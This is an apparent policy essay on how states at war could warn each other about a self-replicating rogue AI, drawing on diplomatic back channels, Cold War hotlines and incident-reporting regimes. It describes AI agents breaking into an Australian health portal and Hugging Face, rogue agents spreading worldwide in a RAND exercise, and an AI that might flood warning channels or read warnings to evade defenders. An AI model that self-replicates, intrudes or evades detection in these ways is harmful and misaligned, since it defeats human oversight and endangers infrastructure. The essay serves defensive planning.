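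The Australian side noticed nothing until the email came. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying an inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the break-in. The email was a fairly good warning, since it described the flaw and offered supporting evidence, but the portal stayed online for another five and a half days. On September 17, officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for September 22.

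A useful warning took days in one case and months in the other, even though both happened in peacetime, between organisations that could telephone each other. If the Hugging Face agents had been copying themselves from July 8, the 12 days that OpenAI needed would have been longer than every window in the growth model except the one for an AI that makes a single attempt a day.

But neither case involved an AI spreading copies of itself in the wild. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so OpenAI had detailed records of their actions and could stop them once it understood what they were doing. A government that found a stranger's AI on its networks would have neither advantage. However, people may respond faster in an emergency than they did in these cases. Services Australia rated the Medicare break-in as low-impact, and its staff let a weekend pass before checking the flaw.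 They would presumably have hurried if the number of affected machines had been growing by the hour.

### What it is and who sent it

By July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it needed four more days and OpenAI's help to learn whose agent it was. Defenders can start searching their machines once they know what to look for, but a government considering retaliation needs to know who is responsible. Schneier, a security expert, writes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis."

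*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a crisis of this kind. Each run lasted two hours and had room for 10 to 16 players, who took the parts of the US president's senior security advisers. About 50 people played. A third were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly RAND analysts.

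The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. The game then jumps forward a week, and they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

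The players' advice in the first round depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The players saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

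That means slow attribution creates danger as well as delay. The players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. In the days before attribution, a government that suspects its enemy could strike the state whose help it will turn out to need. Governments would suspect each other more readily in wartime than they did in the exercise, where the United States and China were at peace.

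In the later discussion of a rogue AI, all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before the crisis began, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They thought such contacts would be hard to set up in time otherwise. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need another way to communicate that they could trust.

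The exercise is most useful as evidence of how people with some experience of government reason when they cannot tell an enemy's attack from an accident. It does not show how long attribution takes, because its designers wrote the week into the scenario. It also does not show what real leaders would do, or how Chinese officials would have interpreted an American overture.

The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A technical warning that accuses nobody could be another such step, since A can send it before its analysts agree on the source.

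AI can shorten the analysis. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. However, the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines. A government that relied on foreign companies for this work could face the same refusals, or lose access because of the war.

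### Whether to tell the enemy

A's leaders now have to decide whether to say anything. No government is known to have faced this choice about a rogue AI, so we mostly have to infer why they might stay silent.

By warning B, A reveals that it has lost control of some of its computers, and perhaps that its best engineers are busy. The RAND players worried about such weakness even without a war, and asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting it while the United States dealt with the attack. A's generals would have more reason to worry, since B is already looking for weak points.

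A warning can also reveal how A gathers intelligence. If A lists the machines in B that hold copies of the AI, B will learn that A can see into those networks, and B will close whatever access A has. A description of how the AI breaks in helps B's hackers as well as its defenders, at least until A has fixed the same flaw in its own systems.

The worst case for A is that the AI came from one of its own laboratories. A warning would then invite blame, and B might treat the escape as an attack or use it to turn neutral states against A. If a secret military programme built the system, the officials who recognise it may not tell their own leaders. A may also stay silent in the hope that the AI will do more damage to B than to A, although copies left in B can spread back to A.

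Two other motives for delay are documented in the Medicare case. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first, so it stayed silent for about a month even though it had no enemy to fear. The other motive was concern about publicity. On September 18, before the Prime Minister's office had heard about the incident, Australian officials were discussing whether OpenAI might announce the break-in before they did, and one planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

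However, the AI keeps spreading while leaders wait, and how far it spreads depends on the doubling time. Suppose A knows of 100 copies and its leaders deliberate for 12 hours. If the copies double every two hours, there are 6,400 by the end of the meeting. If they double every ten hours, there are about 230, and if they double every two and a half days, about 115. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable only when the AI spreads slowly, and on the first day leaders may not know whether it does.

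A may not be able to keep the secret, since the copies are on B's machines too. If B finds them and traces them to A before A has said anything, a later denial will sound like an excuse. A warning that arrives before then is at least some evidence of good faith.

A can also limit what it reveals by sending only the digital fingerprints of files found on its own machines and leaving out what it knows about B's machines. This would protect A's intelligence sources, but B would have to search more widely, which takes longer. Leaving out where the AI came from is riskier, because B is bound to ask, and if it later learns that A knew, it will have less reason to believe A's next message.

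Hugging Face provides an example of an early warning based on partial evidence. It disclosed the attack three days after it ended, saying that it did not know which model was responsible and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

Yet OpenAI saw that warning and did not recognise its own agents in it. The warning described the method of attack in general terms and gave no addresses or account names. When the companies compared specific credentials on July 20, they found the connection the same day. A first message to B can be short and uncertain, but it should contain something B's engineers can look up.

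An early warning may be wrong. B might shut down data centres for nothing, suspect that A intended this, and ignore the next warning. A can reduce that risk by saying how sure it is and sending corrections, but its leaders still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Unless the two states have agreed on a trigger beforehand, A's leaders will be debating this while the AI spreads.

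## How a warning travels through a neutral state

Once A's leaders have agreed to warn B, someone has to carry the message. The best-documented relay through a neutral state took place in January 2020, when Switzerland passed messages between Washington and Tehran after the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most important general. The two countries came close to war but avoided it, and the messages had nothing to do with AI. Still, reporters learned how the messages travelled and how long some steps took.

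### One message from Washington to Tehran

Most of the detail comes from *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article for which Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon (2020) spoke to American, Swiss and Iranian officials.

The first message was short and urged Iran not to escalate. American officials sent it immediately after confirming Soleimani's death on Friday, January 3. They had little to work out because their own government had ordered the strike. A government that has just found an unknown AI on its servers would need longer to decide what to write.

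The message went by encrypted fax over a Swiss government network that links the foreign ministry in Bern with the Swiss embassies in Washington and Tehran. Two enemies can't easily set up such a link themselves. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) explains that both ends of an encrypted line need the same algorithms, and governments don't like to share theirs. The fax arrived in a sealed room at the embassy in Tehran, on equipment that requires key cards held only by the most senior officials. A Swiss diplomat then took the message to the Iranians by hand.

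Accounts differ on who that diplomat was. Hinshaw and colleagues write that Ambassador Markus Leitner handed the message to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, early on Friday morning. *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde* (Widmer, 2020) repeats this and adds that Leitner set off without delay. But the Swiss foreign ministry identified a different diplomat at the time. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by Military Times, it said that the chargé d'affaires "was informed of Iran's position and in turn delivered the message". It also told Swissinfo that Iran had summoned the chargé that day.

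A chargé d'affaires normally runs an embassy while the ambassador is away. Leitner may have seen Zarif before dawn, and the chargé may have gone to the ministry later. Or the chargé may have made the only delivery, and the officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal a week later may have credited it to Leitner. The titles are weak evidence, because *FM spox*, a report by Iran's state news agency, calls the Swiss envoy both ambassador and chargé.

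The difference matters for speed. If Leitner went straight to Zarif, the Swiss got a meeting with a minister in the middle of the night, but if the chargé made the only delivery, the message may have waited until Iran summoned him to protest the killing.

Iran answered the same day. Press TV's *Iran summons Swiss envoy for second time in single day* (2020) quotes an Iranian spokesman saying that the ministry called the Swiss chargé back that evening to give him its reply. The Jerusalem Post reports that this happened hours after the American message arrived. Two days later Zarif gave the Swiss ambassador another message, which American officials found more restrained.

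| Date in Iran | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 3, night | Washington confirms Soleimani's death and sends its first message. |
| January 3, early morning | The message reaches Zarif, according to the Wall Street Journal. |
| January 3, evening | Iran gives the Swiss chargé its reply. |
| January 5 | Zarif gives the Swiss ambassador a more restrained message. |
| January 8 | Iran fires missiles at bases housing American troops, then sends word that its retaliation is over. |

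### Minutes for the fax, hours for the people

Only the last message in the table has precise times. According to a New York Times account carried by Pulse Uganda, it went on to Washington within five minutes of receipt. Baek's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, citing the same newspaper, reports that the embassy in Tehran took two minutes to send it to the Swiss embassy in Washington and to Brian Hook, the American envoy for Iran, and that President Trump had it within five minutes.

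Five minutes is probably close to the fastest a relay can be. The five minutes began when the Swiss received the message, so they leave out the time Iran took to write it. The people who received the message in Washington were already following the attack and waiting for news.

The fax of January 3 presumably needed only minutes too, but the whole exchange took much longer. Press TV's report of Iran's reply is stamped 5:49 pm, without a time zone. If that is Greenwich time, it was 9:19 pm in Tehran, and the strike, the message and the reply all happened in less than 22 hours. Most of that time went on carrying the message to the ministry, the Iranians' deliberations and calling the chargé back, none of which a faster machine would have shortened.

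Foreign ministers can communicate faster by telephone than through an intermediary. Crisis Group's *The Urgent Need for a U.S.-Iran Hotline* (2020) describes how Iran detained ten American sailors in 2016 after their boats drifted into its waters. Secretary of State John Kerry was on the phone with Zarif within 30 minutes of hearing about it, and the two spoke at least five times in about ten hours. Iran released the sailors the next morning. At its January 3 pace, the Swiss relay would have allowed perhaps one question and one answer in those ten hours.

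The 2020 evidence has some weaknesses. Most of the officials were anonymous, and those on the Swiss side had a reason to make the channel look good, because Switzerland was then seeking Washington's approval for its banks to finance food and medicine exports to Iran. Blaze Media's *Iran sent 'multiple messages' to let the US know* (2020) also relays a CNN report that Iran sent the January 8 message through at least three back channels. Zarif announced on Twitter that Iran had "concluded" its response, and 13 minutes later Trump tweeted that all was well. The Swiss message may have persuaded Trump to stand down, as the New York Times reported, but Zarif's tweet could account for much of that decision.

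Iran's use of several channels is worth copying. Sending a warning about an AI three times takes almost no effort, and if one embassy has closed, another may be open. B can also compare the copies to spot errors.

### Three conditions for a channel

Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran* quotes three conditions for such a channel from Philippe Welti, a retired ambassador who once ran the Swiss channel in Tehran. Messages must be able to pass at any hour, the channel must be completely confidential, and the messenger must not add to or change the message.

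The Swiss seem to have met the first condition in 2020. Swissinfo's *Who is Trump’s Swiss postman in Tehran?* notes that ambassadors must be reachable day and night, and that work for the two countries took up to half of Leitner's time even before the crisis. The first message got through on a Friday, Iran's weekly day of rest.

But Iran had just lost a general, so its leaders were presumably awake. A warning about an AI might arrive on a quiet night and reach a duty official at a ministry who has never heard of self-replication. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unseen for a day and a half in an inbox that accepted messages around the clock. The intermediary can keep its own end of the channel open all night, but it can't make B's ministry do the same.

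Confidentiality makes it easier for A to send a warning, since neither the public nor A's other rivals need to learn that A has lost control of some of its computers. But the confidentiality can't last, because B has to pass the technical details to the companies that run its networks, and A should expect those details to leak after that.

The encryption may also be weaker than the users believe. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* recounts that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. It adds that a competitor, Omnisec, sold less secure devices even to Swiss federal agencies. This doesn't show that anyone read the faxes of 2020. If another government read a warning about an AI, the harm would be small, and that government might start searching its own networks. The harm would be much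 greater if the AI read the warning and learned which of its copies the defenders had found.

A written message easily meets the third condition. Welti was thinking mainly of spoken messages, which a go-between can change without meaning to. A former American official warned Crisis Group of a "telephone game" for the same reason. But in an AI emergency, an exact copy may not be enough, because B's officials will want to know how sure A is, or what a technical term means. A messenger who follows Welti's rule can't answer and has to carry the question back to A, which could take most of another day.

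### The wars of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran were at war in 2026, so their case is closer to that of A and B. American and Israeli air strikes began on February 28. Two days later, Switzerland said its channel had remained active in both directions (Reuters, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*, 2026).

However, the Swiss foreign ministry, the FDFA (2026), closed the embassy in Tehran on March 11 because it could no longer guarantee its staff's safety. The embassy was already small. Anews' *Switzerland closes Iran embassy over increasing security risk* (2026) reports that it had six Swiss and 18 local employees about a week before the closure, after four other Swiss had left on March 3. The ambassador and the remaining five left by land on the day it closed. Four people returned in the week of April 24 to prepare a gradual reopening. The embassy had also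 closed from June 20 to July 6, 2025, because of the fighting between Israel and Iran (FDFA, 2025).

The Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026) states that the channel stayed open during the embassy's six-week closure, and the FDFA says it can exercise the mandate from anywhere. Neither announcement explains how messages reached the Iranian government during the closure. The Swiss could have telephoned or sent messages through Iranian diplomats in other countries. But no Swiss diplomat was in Tehran to hand the minister a message, so the times from 2020 may not apply.

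Pakistan, which represents Iran's interests in Washington, became the chief mediator. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* that Pakistan's negotiating team relayed messages over a secure system, and that staff could face life in prison for leaks. Pakistan's army chief had a direct line to Trump. The article gives no times for individual messages, but it describes several delays that would matter in an AI emergency.

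The longest delay was probably in getting messages from the Iranian officials who received them to the leader who had to approve a deal. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has been in deep hiding since the start of the war. On June 7 Pakistan's interior minister was in Tehran with a message for Khamenei that urged him to accept the deal. Egypt's intelligence chief had opened a separate line to the head of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, who was in touch with Khamenei. A message could thus reach Tehran in minutes but still have to be passed on to Khamenei before anyone could act on it. The two sides signed the deal ten days after the minister's visit, though bargaining and renewed fighting took up most of that time.

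The war also hindered the mediators. Qatar refused to mediate while Iran was firing at it, and joined only in mid-May. On June 11, as the United States and Iran exchanged strikes, a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stuck on the tarmac in Tehran. A warning that has to be carried in person could be delayed in the same way.

Direct contact was faster when it existed. Ynet's *Advisers were certain Trump would approve an Iran strike* relays a Washington Post report about a crisis in January, before the war. Iran's foreign minister texted the American envoy Steve Witkoff, who passed the message to Trump, and Trump put off a decision to strike.

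### Where else a relay can fail

Translation is quick for a sentence such as "do not escalate". In 1980 Iran's foreign minister, who had studied in Paris, could speak French with the Swiss ambassador, so they didn't need a translator. A page of technical instructions needs a translator who knows the subject, and a foreign ministry may not have one on duty at night. If the translator confuses a model's weights with the program that runs them, B's engineers will look for the wrong files.

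Officials in B could also hold the message back. Crisis Group found that officers might hesitate to risk their careers by appearing willing to cooperate with an arch-enemy. A junior diplomat in B who receives an unlikely story from the enemy has the same worry and may wait for a superior. The messenger's rank therefore matters, since an ambassador can ask for the minister. Crisis Group preferred Oman to the United Nations as an intermediary partly because it doubted that the UN could reach the top of Iran's military quickly.

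Domestic politics can stop an exchange even after messages have reached the leaders. In early 1980 Switzerland hosted secret talks in Bern about the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran. According to Widmer, the negotiators agreed on a plan, but Ayatollah Khomeini left the decision to Iran's parliament, and the Swiss effort stalled.

Finally, a fax needs a working line. The Swiss may use devices that scramble the signal from an ordinary fax machine before it enters the public telephone network. Bombs could cut that network, and so could A or B, since disconnecting networks is an obvious first defence against an AI that spreads through them. If B disconnected its international lines before the warning arrived, it would not receive the technical details it needed to find the copies. An embassy with its own satellite link would be less exposed.

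The AI might also interfere, as one group in the RAND exercise expected. It could do this without breaking the encryption, by blocking the line or by emailing B's ministry so many false warnings that the real one would look like another fake.

### What a diplomatic note can't carry

Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw and colleagues that messages on the channel are always precisely phrased and unemotional. That style suits a denial such as "this is not our attack", but it works less well for a warning such as "look for this on your networks", because B's engineers need data they can feed into a computer.

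A log file is especially hard to send by fax. The roughly 17,000 events from the Hugging Face attack, printed one to a line with 50 lines to a page, would fill about 340 pages. At a minute per page, faxing them would take about 5 hours and 40 minutes, and B's engineers would then have to turn the pages back into text. A could send a summary instead, but it might leave out details that B could match with its own records, like the credentials in the Hugging Face case.

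A digital fingerprint is short enough to fax but easy to spoil. A common type is a string of 64 letters and digits that a program computes from a file. Suppose B's staff type it in from the page and get one character in 1,000 wrong. The chance of at least one error in a fingerprint is then

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%

or about one in 16. A fingerprint with a single wrong character matches nothing. B's engineers would search, find no trace of the AI, and perhaps conclude that A had lied. A could reduce this risk by printing the fingerprints as a barcode that B can scan, if both sides had agreed on the format.

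Even a perfectly copied fingerprint won't match a file once the AI has changed one byte of it. A would do better to add a description of how the AI breaks in and what it does afterwards, because the AI can't change these as easily. A can convey this reasonably well in words if someone on each side understands the subject.

A list of affected machines goes out of date as the AI copies itself. A thousand network addresses would fit on 20 pages, but if the copies double every two hours and the list takes six hours to reach B's engineers, it will cover only an eighth of the copies by then. The list would still help the engineers see where the AI started and what kind of machine it tends to run on.

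A warning sent on paper can't infect B's computers. Some equipment on the market can encrypt email as well as faxes, so the warning could also go as a file, but B might not dare to open it. A file or memory stick from an enemy is a classic way to plant malicious software, and this one would come with an urgent request to load it onto the computers that defend B's networks. A former US Navy official suggested a similar precaution to Crisis Group: a telephone line from the United States to Oman, a second from Oman to Iran, and a physical gap between the two so that malware could not cross. Having a person relay messages between the lines makes such an arrangement safe, but also slow.

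Two sides can interpret the same words differently even when a message contains no technical data. In April 2026 the mediators secured a truce between the United States and Iran, but less than 24 hours later the parties were giving different accounts of what it covered (Fortune, 2026). Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, blames this partly on the Pakistani mediators' difficulty getting both sides to agree on the exact terms. He is not a neutral judge of a rival mediator, but the two sides did disagree about what the truce covered. If A and B agreed to "shut down affected systems" at noon but understood "affected" differently, copies of the AI would survive on one side.

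### What the intermediary adds

A slow channel is still useful if it is the only one left. On April 7, 2026, Trump publicly threatened Iran with destruction. Less than 30 minutes later, Iranian officials told Egypt they had cut off direct communication with American negotiators, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Mediation continued, and Trump announced the truce that evening, about 90 minutes before his own deadline. Leaders who can't be seen talking to an enemy can still receive a message from a neutral ambassador, so A and B might keep an intermediary even if they had a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

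An intermediary also shows B who sent the message. Anyone can forge an email, and AI can imitate a minister's voice on the telephone. An ambassador who has met B's foreign minister many times is far harder to impersonate. His visit is good evidence that the warning comes from A's government, though it doesn't prove that the warning is true.

It is less clear whether the intermediary can make the warning more believable. On April 24, 1980, the day the Swiss mandate took effect, the United States tried to rescue the hostages in Tehran by force and failed. Iran's foreign minister summoned the Swiss ambassador, Erik-Roger Lang, who swore that nobody in Switzerland had known about the operation. Lang later told Widmer that the minister believed him. When Iran released the hostages in January 1981, the Americans feared that it would keep some of them. The plane took off only after Lang had boarded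 and collected the signatures of all 52.

In both cases Lang vouched for something he knew or could check himself. He could count hostages, but an ambassador can't tell whether a file on a server is a rogue AI. An ambassador who assured B that A's warning was true would be guessing, and a wrong guess would damage the trust that makes the channel work. He would also break Welti's rule that the messenger should add nothing of his own.

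A neutral state could help more by checking its own computers for the AI. An AI that has crossed from A to B may well have reached the intermediary too. If Swiss engineers searched Swiss servers and found the files A had described, Switzerland could tell B in a separate message, without changing A's text. B would then have confirmation from a state that is not its enemy. To do this quickly, the intermediary would need engineers who could read A's evidence as soon as it arrived.

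## Procedures agreed before the crisis

Much of the delay in the cases so far came from people working out during an emergency what they could have settled beforehand. If OpenAI and Services Australia had agreed on a deadline for preliminary findings and a contact address that someone monitored at night, the Medicare portal might have closed weeks earlier.

A standing procedure between A and B would have to specify what triggers a warning, which office receives it, what form the message takes, how B checks that it is genuine, when a reply is due, and which responses are available.

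The trigger probably saves the most time, because it settles in advance how much evidence is enough. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, offer a model. Officials answer four yes-or-no questions about an event, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and any two yeses oblige them to report it. An AI version might ask:

- Is a complete model running on a machine whose owner did not install it?
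- Do the logs show that it arrived from another machine without human help?
- Have the same files turned up on a machine with a different owner?
- Has any copy contacted an address abroad?

A's engineers could answer all four questions without knowing who built the system. In the invented example of six twelve-hour stages, the warning would no longer have to wait for attribution, which would save twelve hours. If the trigger also cut the decision to warn from twelve hours to one, the total would fall from 72 hours to 49, within the 60-hour window.

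The other items each save less time. If the receiving office has staff on duty at all hours, a message doesn't have to wait until morning to be read. Fixed fields reduce drafting and much of the translation, since both sides can translate the headings and technical terms in advance. If B hasn't acknowledged the message by an agreed deadline, A knows to try another route. With a menu of numbered responses, B's leaders can pick an answer instead of composing one.

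None of this helps A notice the AI sooner or makes B's engineers search faster.

### A specimen warning

The warning below is only an illustration. The states, times and figures are invented, and no government is known to use such a format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 1; "look for this on your networks" |
| Sent | March 14, 06:40 UTC, from A's duty office to B's duty office |
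| Authentication | Digital signature |
| Finding | An AI system is copying itself, weights included, without human help |
| Extent | First copy March 13, 18:00. By March 14, 06:00, 38 copies, at least 5 of them in B |
| Doubling time | 2 to 3 hours (estimate) |
| Confidence | Copying: certain. Origin: unknown. A accuses nobody |
| How to find it | File fingerprints, as a barcode; 200 words on how the system breaks in and what it does next |
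| A's own measures | A is isolating affected machines at home and taking no action on B's networks |
| Request | Acknowledge by 08:40, then choose a response from the agreed menu |
| Next message | 10:40, whether or not A has news |

B can estimate how long it has from the extent and the doubling time. The AI grew from one copy to 38 in twelve hours, doubling about every 2.3 hours. At that rate, it would reach 1,000 copies at around 17:00. The number of copies would nearly double during the two hours allowed for an acknowledgement.

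The confidence field shows what A knows and what it doesn't, so B can act on the known facts without waiting for the rest. A's leaders might leave out the five copies in B to protect their intelligence sources, so the format should let them leave a field blank.

To use digital signatures, each state would give the other a public key in peacetime, a long number that anyone may see, and keep a matching private key secret. A's duty office runs the message and its private key through a published formula to get the signature, and B checks the result with A's public key. The check fails if even one character has changed, so an intermediary can't alter the message without B noticing. The check would also catch a miscopied fingerprint, so B would ask for the message again instead of searching for the wrong file. Neither side has to reveal its secret ciphers.

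A signature, like an ambassador's visit, proves only who sent the message. If the AI stole A's private key, it could send false warnings in A's name, so A should keep the key on a device with no network connection.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The best-known standing arrangement between enemies, the Washington-Moscow hotline, came out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 26, 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter that took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet embassy in Washington was no faster. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would take his telegrams to the Western Union office without stopping to chat. Khrushchev announced the decisive concession over Radio Moscow.

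In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link. It specified the equipment (teletype machines, which print text), the route and the recipient, but not when to use the line or what to write. Each side had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later recalled learning when the Six-Day War began in 1967 that the line still ended in the Pentagon because nobody had extended it to the White House.

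The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Each side must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with those systems. The two governments are to use the 1963 hotline for urgent messages.

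The 1971 agreement is perhaps the closest Cold War parallel to a warning about a rogue AI, because it requires a government to report an unidentified object before it knows whose it is. Ruhl proposes an AI incidents agreement modelled on it, which could also require advance notice of major training runs. But the 1971 agreement also relies on the state whose weapon is involved to try to make it harmless, and a rogue AI's owner may be unknown or unable to stop it.

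The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, standardised the form of notifications. An agreement that year requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The centres also carried notifications required by later arms treaties. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on nuclear arsenals, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

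In February 2023 Russia suspended New START amid the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Evidently, a short message that both sides need is more likely to survive a political break than a large treaty is. A launch notice is easy to write, though, because the sender planned the event and knows all the facts.

### Reactors and epidemics

Governments have also agreed on how to report accidents that spread across borders by themselves.

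Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout on the morning of April 28, and Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to report a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. The state first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds details such as the cause, the weather, measurements and protective measures as they become available. It can notify affected states directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body.

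The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it lets the notifying state judge whether a release matters abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported a release. Levels in Europe were low, so the responsible state could have argued that it had no duty to report. A trigger for AI warnings would be harder to evade if it depended on facts that engineers can check, such as the presence of two copies of an AI on machines with different owners.

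Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event, and it may take up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. In 24 hours, the number of copies of an AI would increase 4,096-fold if it doubled every two hours, or by about a third if it doubled every two and a half days.

The WHO can also ask a state about an outbreak it has heard about from other sources, and the state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. By its own timeline, it asked China for information on January 1, 2020, and received it on January 3. Even in peacetime, a fixed deadline did not guarantee that a state would answer a neutral body promptly.

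| Arrangement | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow line, 1963 | Left to the leaders | Head of government | Free text | "Prompt delivery" |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Possible detonation, unidentified objects, interference with warning systems | The other government | Not fixed | Immediately |
| Missile launch notices, 1988 | Planned launch | Risk reduction centre | Date, launch area, impact area | 24 hours before launch |
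| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Release that could affect another state's safety | Affected states and the IAEA | Time, place and nature, then updates | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Two yeses out of four | WHO | Public health information on the event | 24 hours after assessment |

None of the five has a list of responses to choose from. A state that receives a nuclear or health warning can usually protect its own people without the sender's agreement, whereas A and B may have to act together to contain a self-replicating AI.

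### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are now setting up the first channel between rival powers specifically for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips.

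Both governments announced an agreement at the end of the summit in Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentence but uses "AI". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

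As of November 16, the channel was still not operational and contacts had relied largely on senior officials talking directly, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent had described the plan at a gala in New York on November 10. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in the week of November 16. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

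As of November 21, neither government appears to have published a trigger, an operator or a response time for the channel. The public statements settle only one of the six items a procedure must specify, namely that each government will be able to reach the other.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of a hotline. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

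It is hard to define which incidents should trigger a warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts any event that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. This definition suits a national database, where records of near misses are useful for learning, but a warning channel that used it would carry so many messages that the urgent ones might go unnoticed. A trigger limited to self-replication would be too narrow for Washington and Beijing, because it would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face. One solution is to sort messages into types and wake a minister only for the most serious.

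Godek and Elmgren want officials to develop shared definitions in a standing dialogue, modelled on the two countries' regular military meetings on safety at sea. Elmgren and Koh would house the channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels are more likely to disrupt military channels. They also want other mechanisms to handle incidents that are clearly adversarial and have been attributed to a state. This would keep accusations out of a technical channel in peacetime, but in wartime B will suspect an attack from the start, and its officials might reject a warning because they think it belongs elsewhere. The rule would be safer if the sender could use the channel for any incident that it had not itself attributed to a state.

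### What the companies have to report

A channel between governments is of little use if the governments don't know what is happening inside the companies. Lee and Hedlin, who pointed out that the United States has no federal reporting duty, make this their central argument in a commentary that also appeared in Delo as *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Some American states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to report the problems to a regulator. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways for the government to receive such reports, but it is not a regulator.

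Lee and Hedlin think China has the opposite problem. Its government has wide powers over technology companies but divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, several ministries and a planning commission. Many of the people with the most technical knowledge work in private institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's internal logs. An American warning might therefore reach an agency that can give orders but can't judge the evidence. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and approve the tests.

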